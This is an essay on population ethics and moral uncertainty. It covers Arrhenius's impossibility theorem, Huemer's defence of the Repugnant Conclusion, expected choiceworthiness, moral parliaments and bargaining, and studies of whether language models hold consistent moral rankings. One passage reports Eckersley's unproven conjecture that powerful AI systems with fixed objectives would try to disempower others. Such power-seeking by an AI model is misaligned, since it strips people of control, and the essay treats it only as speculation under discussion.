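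Lissia and Sprenger would let people combine two obligations only when it is permissible to fulfil both, and they restrict combining beliefs in a similar way. This prevents the conclusion that Laura is obliged to do everything. She can still infer quite a lot, including that she should report all but one of the claims correctly. But she can't work out which claim to get wrong, so she never reaches a decision. Jay can simply publish his book, but Laura has to either include a mistake or leave it out, and either way she fails to do something she ought to do.

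In practice, Laura would probably give up the claim that matters least. This is sensible, but she would be treating one of her obligations as less important than the others. Similarly, a health official may have to choose between saving one patient and curing many minor ailments. However inconsistent the official's principles are, the official can fund only one option and will have to act against one of those principles.

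An official with inconsistent principles can also choose whichever one suits them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary country in which one law denies the vote to anyone who isn't Caucasian and another gives it to all landowners. Phil isn't Caucasian, but he owns a small farm. The conflict doesn't cause anarchy, and a judge could resolve it by revising one of the laws. Until then, an official could turn Phil away under the first law and let a personal friend in the same position vote under the second.

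Individuals face this temptation too. In Peter Singer's famous example, a person can save a drowning child but will ruin their clothes by doing so. Most people think they would have to save the child, but that they don't have to give what the clothes are worth to save a child far away. Many also see no important moral difference between the two cases. Someone who keeps all three beliefs can appeal to whichever lets them give up the least at the time.

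Excusing contradictions would also weaken a useful kind of criticism. Opponents of American slavery pointed out that a country whose founders had declared all men equal was keeping people as slaves. If inconsistency were no fault, slaveholders could have admitted it and carried on. A defender of commonsense morality can reply that inconsistency is excusable only when every way of removing it is intolerable, and that freeing the slaves was not intolerable. The restriction is reasonable, but many slaveholders said they found abolition intolerable. To apply it, we would need to judge what is intolerable without being swayed by what we stand to lose.

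Circular rankings cause further problems, even without money pumps. Take three futures, A, B and C, and suppose someone thinks that B is better than A, C is better than B, and A is better than C. A die will decide which future comes about, and they can choose between two gambles:

| Die shows | First gamble | Second gamble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or 2 | A | B |
| 3 or 4 | B | C |
| 5 or 6 | C | A |

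By this person's ranking, the second gamble turns out better whatever the die shows. But both gambles give each future a one in three chance, so neither seems better. To avoid a contradiction, the person must deny either that a gamble is better if it always turns out better, or that two gambles with the same chances of the same futures are equally good.

*On Larry Temkin's Rethinking the Good* (2015) raises the worry that giving up transitivity would bring all moral reasoning "to an abrupt halt", because transitivity is closely connected to logical consistency. This is probably too pessimistic, since people can discuss whether to keep a promise without ranking three futures in a circle. But the gambles show that a circular ranking can cause trouble for principles that seemed unrelated to it.

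### True, reasonable or wise

Someone who defends commonsense morality could mean that it is true, that it is reasonable to believe, or that it is wise to follow. The impossibility results can't show that it is true, since inconsistent convictions can't all be true. Only dialetheists, who think that some contradictions are true, would disagree. Their best-known example is "This sentence is not true", which seems to be true if it isn't and untrue if it is. But even a true contradiction about headaches wouldn't help commonsense morality, because it would still be true that enough headaches are worse than a death.

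The results give some support to the view that it is reasonable to keep believing most of commonsense morality. A person who switches to a consistent theory has to accept something very hard to believe, and may end up with more false beliefs than before. Suppose 990 of someone's thousand moral convictions are true. Switching to a consistent theory that gets 100 of those thousand questions wrong would leave them with 100 false beliefs instead of 10. Nobody knows whether commonsense is that accurate, and the theorems provide no evidence that it is. But they make it harder to argue that people should switch just for the sake of consistency. Someone who can't tell which conviction to give up can reasonably wait, provided they become less sure of the ones that conflict.

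Whether it is wise to follow commonsense morality is mostly a practical question, and the theorems have little bearing on it. Even a utilitarian who thinks commonsense morality is false may recommend following its rules, and we would have to look at how people behave to know whether this is good advice. Conflicts are rare enough in private life that people can usually follow commonsense. A government choosing a climate policy or dividing a health budget may not be able to, because commonsense can support incompatible options. The government would then be wiser to decide in advance which principle gives way, and to apply that decision to everyone, than to let officials choose after they know who will benefit.

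## How could one choose the least bad theory?

To decide which principle to give up, we have to compare what we would lose by rejecting each one. If every theory of population, harm and risk has some unwelcome implication, one such implication isn't enough to refute a theory. A critic who objects that the total view implies the Repugnant Conclusion also has to name a rival theory and show that its implications are easier to accept overall.

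The theory that comes out best in this comparison may still be unlikely to be true. If someone gives five theories probabilities of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent, the first is the most likely of the five but has a 70 per cent chance of being false.

### Which condition takes the blame?

Suppose someone has studied Arrhenius's 2011 theorem and is still 99 per cent sure of two of its conditions and 97 per cent sure of another two. Their doubts about these four add up to 1 + 1 + 3 + 3, or 8 per cent, so there is at least a 92 per cent chance that all four are true. If all four are true, the fifth is false, so this person can be at most 8 per cent sure of the fifth.

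Which condition ends up with the 8 per cent depends on the person:

| Condition | Total utilitarian | Critic of aggregation | Critical-level theorist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Egalitarian Dominance | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| General Non-Extreme Priority | 97% | at most 8% | 97% |
| Non-Elitism | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Weak Non-Sadism | 99% | 97% | at most 8% |
| Weak Quality Addition | at most 8% | 99% | 99% |

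All three reason correctly. The total utilitarian argues from the other four conditions against Weak Quality Addition, while the critic of aggregation argues from Weak Quality Addition against General Non-Extreme Priority. Comparing their arguments shows where they disagree, but it gives neither a reason to change their mind.

The 8 per cent limit applies to people's confidence *after* they learn of the theorem. Suppose someone began 99, 99, 97 and 97 per cent sure of four conditions and 90 per cent sure of the fifth, and treated the five as independent. On learning that they can't all be true, this person should move to about 94, 94, 82, 82 and 41 per cent, losing the most confidence in the fifth condition but some in each of the others.

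It may be reasonable to keep even the least compelling condition. Moberger notes that a condition can be less compelling than each of the others without being less compelling than all the others combined. If someone begins 80 per cent sure of each of four independent conditions and 70 per cent sure of the fifth, the chance that all four are true is only about 41 per cent. After learning of the theorem, this person should still be about 58 per cent sure of the fifth condition.

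### Huemer's defence of the Repugnant Conclusion

To make progress, people with different starting points need reasons to trust some intuitions less than others. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, lists five signs that we should revise an intuition:

1. It conflicts with other firm and widely shared intuitions.
2. Some plausible bias or mistake would explain why people have it.
3. There is more than one independent argument against it.
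4. It has little support from other intuitions or from any theory.
5. The opposite view has a natural theoretical explanation.

Huemer thinks the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion shows all five. It conflicts with a version of Parfit's argument in which adding the extra people slightly benefits everyone who already exists. Everyone who would exist in either world then has a selfish reason to prefer the larger one, at least if existing can be better for a person than never existing.

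The rival theories also have implications that are hard to accept. Parfit's preferred alternative was perfectionism, which holds that losing one of the best things in life makes the world worse even if people gain a great deal overall. Huemer objects that it could then be more important for a few people to hear Mozart than for millions to have food and medical care, and Parfit himself sometimes found the view crazy.

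Much of Huemer's case concerns bias. People who compare a million excellent lives with a vast number of drab ones may imagine living in each world and ask which they would prefer, which leaves out how many people get to live at all. People also have trouble feeling the difference between large numbers, so a billion years of pleasure excites them little more than a million. And they underestimate how much small amounts can add up to. If you could fold a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick in half fifty times, it would be about 18 million miles thick. Huemer expects most people to guess less than a hundred feet.

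These biases are a good reason to distrust the intuition, but they don't show that the drab lives are better. Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, distinguishes evidence that a claim is false from evidence that our way of judging it is unreliable. If we would recoil from a trillion drab lives whether or not they were better, our recoil isn't evidence about whether they are. The case that they are better has to come from arguments such as Parfit's, and critics can question their premises too.

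We can check for a large-number bias by making the numbers smaller. Stuart Rachels holds that no amount of mild pleasure is as good as fifty years of ecstasy. Huemer replaces the fifty years with one second, and a thousand years of mild pleasure then seems better. He infers that we prefer the fifty years of ecstasy only because we can't grasp how long the mild pleasure would have to last. This may be right, but Rachels could answer that one second is too short for ecstasy to have its special value.

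### What people say about populations

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, tested such judgements in nine online experiments with 5,776 participants. In one of them, 789 Americans compared two civilisations that differed only in size. The researchers told them that neither would face overpopulation or run out of resources. Participants rated their preference from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller civilisation) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger one), with 4 meaning no preference.

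| Everyone is | 1,000 or 10,000 people | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Happy | 5.1 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Unhappy | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.3 |

If all large numbers felt much the same, the ratings should approach 4 as the populations grow. The ratings for happy civilisations roughly do, ending slightly below 4. But the ratings for unhappy civilisations move further from 4, so participants became more sensitive to size when suffering was involved. Some comments suggest that participants still worried about crowding. Huemer's explanation therefore seems to account for only part of the results.

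In another experiment, participants compared 1,000 people at a happiness level of 100 with larger populations at lower levels. On average, they preferred 100,000 people at level 90, had no clear preference when the larger population was at 70, and preferred the original 1,000 when it was at 50, even when it contained a billion people. Level 50 is halfway between a neutral life and the best bliss imaginable, so participants can't have been mistaking barely good lives for bad ones. Anyone who finds this preference hard to defend has some reason to distrust the similar intuition about drab lives.

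Reflection made a modest difference. On a scale where 4 meant equally good, participants gave the billion people at 50 an average rating of 2.9 when asked to follow their gut reaction and 3.6 when asked to think long and hard.

In the strangest result, participants compared 1,000 people at −100 with a population of the same 1,000 people plus another 1,000 at −90. They tended to judge the second population better, apparently because its average was higher. Yet when the researchers asked in general terms about adding unhappy people who are less unhappy than the average, participants said it was bad. The first judgment is a good candidate for an intuition to discount, since the same people reject it when asked directly.

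Poor arithmetic doesn't fully explain the preference for high averages. In another experiment, only 47 per cent of participants recognised that 4,000 people at 60 and 6,000 people at 40 have the same total happiness. But those who did all the sums correctly also preferred the smaller, happier population.

The experiments also help to show which intuitions are widely shared. Participants thought that adding a happy person made the world better, about as much as adding an equally unhappy person made it worse, whereas many philosophers find it intuitive that adding a happy person is neutral. How heavily people weigh suffering seems to depend on the question, since participants gave it more weight when they judged whole populations. If a world contained both extremely happy and extremely unhappy people, they thought, on average, that about 75 per cent had to be extremely happy for the world to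 be better than no world at all.

### Evolution, culture and formal principles

In *Revisionary Intuitionism*, Huemer recommends distrusting intuitions that natural selection, our own culture or self-interest would have given us whether or not they were true. Peter Singer used this kind of reasoning in his qualified defence of infanticide. He argued that newborn babies lack the features that give a being a right to life. He thought the horror this provokes was weak evidence against his view, because evolution gave people an instinct to protect babies, babies look small and helpless, and Plato, Aristotle and Seneca all approved of killing deformed infants.

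This way of discounting intuitions can easily go too far. Evolution would also have led people to think that their own pain is bad, and many cultures have accepted slavery. Huemer can reply that we should look for a large body of intuitions that support one another, and that the judgement against slavery fits well with many other beliefs. But then an intuition's origin matters much less than how well it fits with the others.

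Huemer puts the most trust in formal principles, such as transitivity, which restrict moral theories without calling anything good or bad. People readily give up most generalisations when somebody finds a counterexample. For instance, it sounds right that if one event caused another, the second wouldn't have happened without the first. But if two assassins fire at the same victim, the faster bullet causes the death even though the slower one would have killed the victim anyway. When people meet an apparent counterexample to transitivity, however, they call it a paradox. Huemer takes this as a sign that we understand *why* transitivity must hold.

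That is a fair reason to keep transitivity, but it doesn't help us choose among Arrhenius's five conditions, which are all substantive claims about which populations are better. Some of Huemer's formal principles are also less neutral than they look. One is that adding something valuable to the world without making anything else worse is an improvement. If a good life counts as something valuable, this is very close to Mere Addition, which many opponents of the Repugnant Conclusion reject.

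### Fitting a curve to noisy data

The philosopher Nick Beckstead compares moral theorising to fitting a curve to noisy data. Suppose a quantity is always twice *x*, but our instrument makes small errors. At *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 it reads 2.3, 3.6, 6.4, 7.7 and 10.2. The best straight line misses all five readings slightly but predicts 12.0 at *x* = 6, the true value. A more complicated curve, with an *x*⁴ term, passes through every reading exactly but predicts 22.3.

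A complicated curve that passes through every data point predicts new data badly because it also fits the errors. If moral intuitions contain errors too, a theory that matches every intuition has probably fitted those errors. Judgements about trolley cases are somewhat unreliable, since they depend partly on the order in which people see the cases. On this view, we should be suspicious of a principle with a special clause for each trolley case, and a simple theory with a few bad verdicts might still be the best one.

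Zhao explains in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* why simplicity could be evidence of truth. Suppose there are ten kinds of act, each of which may or may not be wrong. A theory of separate duties allows 2¹⁰, or 1,024, patterns of right and wrong. A theory on which a single feature makes acts wrong might allow only ten, one for each candidate feature. If the pattern we observe is one of those ten, and the patterns each theory allows are equally likely under it, then the observed pattern is about a hundred times more probable under the simple theory than under the theory of separate duties.

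In practice the advantage is smaller. Someone who believes in separate duties needn't start from even odds that injuring people is wrong. Zhao also notes that the answer depends on how complicated we expected morality to be and how reliable we think our judgements are. W. D. Ross thought the basic duties were self-evident, so it made sense for him to keep them all and accept a less tidy theory.

The comparison with a curve also assumes that there is a moral truth that intuitions can get wrong. Zhao doesn't require this truth to be independent of human attitudes, but without any moral truth it is unclear what the "errors" would be. Someone who thinks morality is only a tool could still want a simple theory because it is easier to use. Zhao replies that people already make most everyday moral judgements without effort, whereas working out all the consequences of an act, as utilitarianism requires,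 can be very hard.

Even if there is a moral truth, a simple theory corrects only errors that point in different directions. If the instrument had added 3 to every reading, the best straight line would be 3 too high everywhere, and we couldn't tell from the data. The philosopher Sharon Street makes a similar objection to moral reasoning. If evolution distorted our values from the start, checking some of them against others won't remove the distortion, because the values we check against are distorted too.

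Huemer answers with the example of six witnesses to a robbery. Two independently report the same licence plate, and the other four each report a different one. Most of the witnesses are wrong, but the matching report is very probably right, because the chance of any two picking the same wrong plate at random is about 1 in 145 million. But this works only if the witnesses haven't conferred, and intuitions with a common evolutionary origin may not be independent either. Huemer adds that we can allow for biases such as self-interest because they push in known directions. This doesn't help with biases that nobody has noticed.

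### Costs without an agreed unit

Counting bad implications won't identify the least bad theory. The total view has a repugnant implication for every possible population of excellent lives, and the average view also has an unlimited number of sadistic ones. We have to judge how bad the implications are, and specialists disagree about that. Huemer finds the sadistic implications of critical-level views much less plausible than the Repugnant Conclusion, but reports that Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson accept them. Huemer's comparison also needs to include the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which follows from the total view.

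People who believe in moral truth can use probability to weigh a theory's bad verdicts against its simplicity. They can ask how much each bad verdict lowers the chance that the theory is true, and how much its simplicity raises it. Zhao argues that people who don't believe in moral truth have no such common unit, so they have no clear way to decide how many intuitions to give up for a simpler theory. But even people who believe in moral truth can assign very different probabilities.

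Some people also refuse to trade away certain verdicts. They might reject any theory that requires a surgeon to cut up a healthy visitor, however well it does elsewhere. We can still compare the theories that remain after one such veto. But if someone's vetoes rule out every theory, the method leaves them no theory to choose, which is the position McMahan feared. They then have to relax a veto or do without a complete theory.

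A veto is easier to defend as a rule about how to act. Someone who thinks utilitarianism is 60 per cent likely to be true could still refuse to kill the visitor, because the killing might be a grave wrong if utilitarianism is false. That refusal doesn't make utilitarianism any less likely to be true, and it raises the question of whether to let several theories guide one's actions.

### Stopping short of the implications

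Comparing theories is harder when authors defend a principle without accepting what follows from it. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2025), Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that this happens in three recent books about how much animals and AI systems matter morally: *The Edge of Sentience* by Jonathan Birch, *Animals, Robots, Gods* by Webb Keane and *The Moral Circle* by Jeff Sebo. In their view, each author endorses principles that seem to put human interests far below those of other beings, then settles for modest reforms.

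For example, suppose the concern we owe a being is proportional to its capacity for pleasure, pain and similar experiences, and that an insect has a millionth of a human's capacity. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, so together they would count for as much as 10¹³ humans, more than a thousand times the present human population. Similarly, suppose that beings who can consciously deliberate as well as humans deserve at least equal rights. If future AI systems can do this and are very numerous, their interests could outweigh ours.

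Doubting that insects are conscious doesn't avoid the conclusion if we go by expected value. In an earlier post on the same blog, Schwitzgebel compares using resources to sustain one human with using them to breed imaginary blissful flies. He supposes that the same resources would produce 100 million flies a day for 100,000 days. There is only a 0.1 per cent chance that the flies feel anything, but if they do, each has a millionth of the pleasure of a human lifetime. Schwitzgebel puts the expected pleasure at a thousand human lifetimes, but these figures multiply to ten thousand.

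Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong don't say whether to accept that humans matter far less than we thought or to reject the principles because that conclusion is absurd. Either response is consistent. But if an author keeps a principle, its unwelcome implications count against the theory whether or not the author endorses them. An author who rejects the implications should revise the principle, and the revised version may have other unwelcome implications.

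Sebo admits that it is strange to think vast numbers of happy insects could be better than billions of happy people, an idea he calls the "rebugnant conclusion". But he has a practical reason for moderation. He argues that insects in the wild probably suffer immensely, because so many die young, and that they will need human help to do better. This is a good reason not to sacrifice humans for insects now, but it would no longer apply if insects could flourish without us.

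## Do the results favour acting on several moral views at once, in people and in AI systems?

Someone who can't tell which theory is least bad might decide not to rely on any single one. Pluralism in ethics can mean at least three things. Value pluralists hold that several things matter in themselves, such as welfare, fairness and keeping promises. People who are morally uncertain think one view is true but don't know which. Political pluralists hold that when people disagree, each side has a claim to be heard, whoever is right. For example, members of a hospital board could believe that saving lives and treating patients equally both matter, they could be unsure whether equal treatment matters, or they could be sure that it doesn't and still give a vote to patients who think it does.

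The impossibility results mainly support moral uncertainty. At most four of Arrhenius's five conditions can be true, so nobody can be certain of them all, and few people can be certain which to reject. The results give little support to value pluralism, because combining welfare with fairness still produces a ranking, which must also break a condition. Political pluralism doesn't depend on the results, because people who disagree about abortion would have a claim to be heard even if somebody had found a perfect theory.

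### Three ways to act on 90 and 10 per cent

Suppose a donor with £1,000 is 90 per cent confident in a moral theory that counts only people alive now, and 10 per cent confident in one that counts everyone who will ever live. The donor can fund malaria bednets, research on preventing human extinction, or a network that detects disease outbreaks.

| Option | Value if only present people count (90%) | Value if everyone counts (10%) | Weighted sum |
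| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bednets | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Extinction research | 1 | 1,000 | 100.9 |
| Outbreak detection | 9.5 | 300 | 38.55 |

The best-known procedure, discussed in MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), is to maximise expected choiceworthiness (MEC). It treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about the weather. For each option, the donor multiplies each theory's score by their confidence in that theory and adds up the results, then picks the option with the highest total. Here the donor would give everything to extinction research, despite being 90 per cent sure that it is the worst of the three options.

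If confidence in the theory that counts everyone fell to 1 per cent, but its scores were ten times larger, research would still score highest, with about 101 against 39 and 11. A theory that a person hardly believes can therefore settle every decision if it implies that the stakes are high enough. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and it is the moral version of the problem about tiny chances of enormous value.

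Another procedure is the moral parliament, which Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed as a metaphor. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it, and the delegates bargain and vote. In the version that Newberry and Ord (2021) prefer in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, the delegates bargain as if a lottery would decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, but the option with the most votes wins. Without a deal, delegates for present people could expect 9.1 (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1), and delegates for everyone could expect 109 (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000). Outbreak detection gives them 9.5 and 300, so both groups gain by agreeing on it.

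The donor could also split the money, giving £900 to bednets and £100 to research. Philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, according to Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant's *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (2025). If the benefits are proportional to the money, the split is worth 9.1 and 109 on the two theories, so both again rank it below outbreak detection. Kaczmarek and colleagues would therefore imagine that each theory has a representative who owns a share of the money and can trade. In this case the representatives would put all of it into outbreak detection.

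MEC needs a common scale for the theories' scores, and critics doubt there is one. It is hard to say how much happiness equals one breach of an absolute prohibition. Bargaining doesn't need a common scale. If we multiplied every score in the "everyone counts" column by a million, the representatives would strike the same deal.

### Chappell's case for splitting

Effective altruists speak of a "train to crazy town" when plausible arguments lead step by step to absurd conclusions. In *The train to crazy town*, Chappell (2026) considers two dangers of following such arguments. One is that speculative causes will far outweigh the interests of people alive now, and the other is that people will do terrible things for the greater good.

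Chappell recommends avoiding swamping through worldview diversification, which means splitting resources among moral outlooks roughly in proportion to their credibility. A person imagines a team of subagents, one of whom might look after shrimp, another the far future, and another the most reliable ways to help people today. If a worldview didn't deserve a place, only its small share can be wasted. Ignoring unusual causes altogether is also risky, since earlier generations who trusted conventional opinion accepted slavery. Chappell grants that MEC might suit ideal agents but thinks it is too dangerous for people, who calculate badly.

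Chappell rejects commonsense constraints in theory but would keep them in practice to guard against terrible acts. People who conclude that theft or violence would serve the greater good are usually mistaken and can't tell when they are, so acting on such reasoning almost always has negative expected value. A good test is whether common sense would recognise the case as a legitimate exception, like lying to a murderer at the door. Chappell adds that moderate deontology offers no better protection, because its constraints give way when the stakes are high enough, which is when people feel tempted to break them.

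This is sensible advice, but like any defence of rules based on human error, it doesn't help with the surgeon case once we stipulate that the killing would do the most good. A deontologist can also accept everything Chappell says about miscalculation and set a very high threshold.

McLaughlin anticipated a different problem in *Getting on a different train*. Methods for handling moral uncertainty also rank options on a common scale, so one theory can swamp the others there too. This is clearly true of MEC. Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident in the average view of populations and 10 per cent confident in the total view. The average view can prefer a million people at welfare 100 to a larger population at welfare 1 by at most 99 points, while the total view's preference for the larger population can grow without limit as that population grows. Even if one point of average welfare counts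 for as much as a billion points of total welfare, MEC favours 900 billion people at welfare 1 over the million at 100, so someone who thinks the Repugnant Conclusion is probably false must act as if it were true.

Fixed shares prevent this kind of swamping, because the total view never receives more than a tenth of the resources. But someone has to decide what counts as a separate worldview and how large its share should be, and Chappell concedes that these decisions are partly arbitrary.

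### Bad verdicts from combined procedures

Splitting resources between moral theories can also be disastrous. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, a flood threatens ten giraffes in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. One theory counts a canary as much as a giraffe, and another counts it a quarter as much. Blocking one shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others. Blocking neither saves six giraffes and twelve canaries. Using half the bricks on each shaft kills all the animals, so it is the worst option on both theories. Suppose instead that representatives of the two theories bargain, and a coin toss decides which shaft to block if they fail to agree. Measured in giraffe lives, the toss has an expected value of 15 on the first theory and 7.5 on the second. Blocking neither shaft is worth 18 and 9, so they agree to that.

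Sometimes no compromise exists. Suppose a person is 90 per cent confident that it would be wrong to push a man, George, in front of a trolley to save two people, and 10 per cent confident that it would be required. A proportional lottery gives George a one in ten chance of being pushed. One of the three authors finds this plausible, while another finds it "wildly unattractive". They suggest that the person could instead choose the option the lottery would most probably select, which spares George. But if the figures were 51 and 49 per cent, the slightly more credible theory would fully determine the choice, even if it implied little difference between the options and the other theory implied that one of them was murder.

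A parliament's majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose a person gives equal credence to three theories, which rank three options as A, B, C, as B, C, A, and as C, A, B. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Newberry and Ord think such cycles are almost unavoidable if a parliament is to avoid fanaticism, citing an early version of the theorem about the devil's tickets.

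Bargaining over one choice at a time can lead to a result that every theory ranks below an available alternative. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to preventing human extinction. She is equally confident in two theories. Utilitarianism slightly favours the killing and strongly favours preventing extinction. Commonsense morality strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours the homeless. If she considers both choices together, she lets the two die and funds extinction prevention, following each theory on the choice where its preference is stronger. If she considers them separately, bargaining may permit her to kill the one and fund the homeless, which both theories rank lower. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply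 that she should bargain over every plan she is capable of deciding on now. This solves Jenny's problem, but people often don't know which choices they will face.

A procedure that combines moral theories is itself a theory of how to act, and it can also give bad verdicts. Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) can give verdicts as bad as those of whichever theory assigns the highest stakes. Bargaining's bad verdicts are mostly wasted opportunities and unstable choices, which are easier to tolerate. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt still found it an open question whether bargaining is better than a version of MEC that puts the theories on a common scale in a more structured way.

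### Eckersley's theorems about AI objectives

Engineers usually train machine learning systems to pursue an objective that ranks every outcome. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argued that the theorems of population ethics apply to any such objective. A full ranking has to break one of the theorems' conditions, even if the system learns it from human feedback or gets it from a parliament of moral theories.

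Self-driving cars will rarely face a true trolley problem, so Eckersley was more concerned with software that allocates doctors' time, assesses criminal defendants or chooses military targets. Few of these systems greatly affect how many people will ever live, but the spectrum argument about headaches and deaths applies to any system that divides a health budget.

Eckersley proposed that high-stakes systems should have partial or uncertain rankings, and proved a minimum for how much they must leave undecided. One large round of Parfit's mere addition argument starts from a population A, adds extra people to make A+, and brings everyone to the same level to make B. Three judgements form a cycle: A+ is at least as good as A, B is at least as good as A+, and A is better than B. Leaving only one comparison undecided isn't possible, because the other two settle it by transitivity. For example,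 the first two judgements imply that B is at least as good as A. At least two comparisons in any such cycle must therefore stay undecided.

A system could instead assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the *n* comparisons in a cycle, so the comparisons' probabilities of being violated add up to at least 1. At least one comparison therefore has a probability of 1/*n* or more of being violated, which is at least 20 per cent when there are five comparisons.

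Eckersley describes an undecided comparison as satisfying a condition "uncertainly". This is generous, since a ranking that gives no verdict still breaks Arrhenius's conditions.

The theorems don't determine which comparisons to leave open, or what a system should do when it faces one of them. Eckersley lists several possibilities, including doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random and looking for a clearly better option, and admits that none is ideal. If two patients need the last ventilator, doing nothing may let both die. Asking a doctor passes the decision to someone whose intuitions conflict in the same way. A system that uses probabilities could take the option most likely to be best if its lead is large enough, and otherwise ask for help. But if it compares options in pairs, its preferences can form a cycle, as the parliament's can, with A probably better than B, B than C,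 and C than A.

Eckersley also conjectured that powerful AI systems whose open-ended objectives are certain would nearly always try to disempower others, whereas systems with uncertain objectives would try to disempower only those who probably threatened a wide range of objectives. Eckersley gave no proof or experimental evidence for these conjectures.

Later work supports the narrower point about incomplete rankings. Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers, without letting anyone call the answers incomparable. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that people who have to choose between incomparable options will look irrational to the system, because they may choose differently next time. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also cites a rule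 for making successive choices that protects agents with incomplete preferences from being exploited through money pumps.

### Designs that combine moral views

Most research on "pluralistic alignment" concerns political pluralism. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that training a model on average human preferences erases legitimate differences between people, though developers could collect feedback in ways that preserve disagreement. Researchers distinguish three kinds of pluralistic model. An Overton model presents the range of reasonable answers, a steerable model adopts the values of the group the user specifies, and a distributional model gives each answer about as often as people in the population would.

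*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes an earlier distributional design that uses a separate language model for each community, such as Democrats and Republicans, and weights each model by its community's share of the population. This works only if each model represents its community well, which is hard to test. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) takes the steerable approach and tries to elicit a group's values by finding the most coherent set of judgements for that group. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) instead instructs a model to list everyone a decision affects, simulate a negotiation between them and treat the result as the moral answer.

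These designs suit a chatbot better than a system that has to act. If 60 per cent of a population would push George and 40 per cent wouldn't, a chatbot can give the two answers in those proportions, but a robot on the bridge has to either push him or not.

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) applies procedures for moral uncertainty to a hypothetical firefighting robot that can attend to only one of two rooms. The right-hand room contains a collapsed person, and the left-hand room has a 50 per cent chance of containing four people. The robot gives 99 per cent credence to a utilitarian theory, which scores the left at −1 and the right at −2, and 1 per cent to a deontological theory, which scores them at −10,000 and −1,000. MEC gives −100.99 for the left and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right because of a theory to which it gives only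 1 per cent credence.

Szabo and colleagues prove that MEC is open to such takeovers however low the credence in the theory that takes over. They propose discarding extreme scores before averaging, or choosing the option with the highest median score, which sends the robot left. But with only two theories, the median is always the score from the theory with more than half the credence, so the 51 per cent problem returns.

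Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, let a robot's credence in a theory vary with the situation and even with the act being assessed. This makes some sense, because a small robot may be able to predict the effects of saving a patient in front of it but not those of saving a hospital's insulin during a blockade. They show that many procedures, including MEC, can then select an act that every theory ranks below another available act. Suppose utilitarianism scores two acts at 10 and 9, and deontology scores them at 2 and 1. If the robot gives utilitarianism 10 per cent credence when it assesses the better act and 90 per cent when it assesses the worse one, the better act gets a weighted score of 2.8 and the worse one gets 8.2. Szabo and Modgil don't think this is necessarily a flaw, but the robot's choice would be hard to explain to someone it harmed, because no theory recommended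 the act.

### Do language models have consistent moral views?

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's choices fit any moral ranking at all. They asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two moral violations, such as physical harm or disloyalty, was worse. Each model answered 12 sets of questions, covering six levels of severity, each with the violations in two orders.

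| Test | Sets that passed, out of 60 |
| --- | --- |
| At least half of the probability follows one ranking in every comparison | 36 |
| At least 90 per cent follows one ranking in every comparison | 8 |
| The choices fit a mixture of several rankings | 13 |

The mixture test matters most for pluralism because a model that drew on several consistent moral views, one at a time, would pass it. Most sets failed. Reversing the order of the violations also changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 cases. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers, four of the five models appeared to share a sensible ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. The averaging had created this order, since it matched none of the individual sets. Reporting only averages can therefore make an inconsistent model appear to strike a wise compromise between moral views.

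The models answered without reasoning first, and newer models that reason may do better. Such effects also occur in people, as the experiments on philosophers and trolleys showed.

Other tests also found instability. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen (2026) collected 129,156 judgements of dilemmas from four models. Superficial changes to a dilemma reversed 7.5 per cent of verdicts, about as often as verdicts changed when the identical question was repeated. Telling the same story from another point of view reversed 24.3 per cent. Some of those reversals may be reasonable, since it can matter who is telling the story. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) found contradictions in up to 78 per cent of pairs of answers even when a model was supposed to follow a single school of ethics, but they tested only three fairly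 small models.

Training a model to be more consistent may not improve its judgement. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind rewarded a model for arguing well about moral dilemmas. They concluded that training can make verdicts steadier when the options change order without improving the moral judgement behind them. Similarly, a perfectly consistent moral theory can still require a surgeon to kill a visitor.

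### The case for a single explicit objective

A single written objective has a major advantage over a bargain between moral views because people can examine it before it harms anyone. Britain's National Health Service, for example, compares treatments partly by the years of life they add, adjusted for quality. Critics can work out whom this measure disadvantages and campaign for exceptions. A simulated negotiation between Kantian and utilitarian views would be much harder to explain to patients who lost a treatment because of it.

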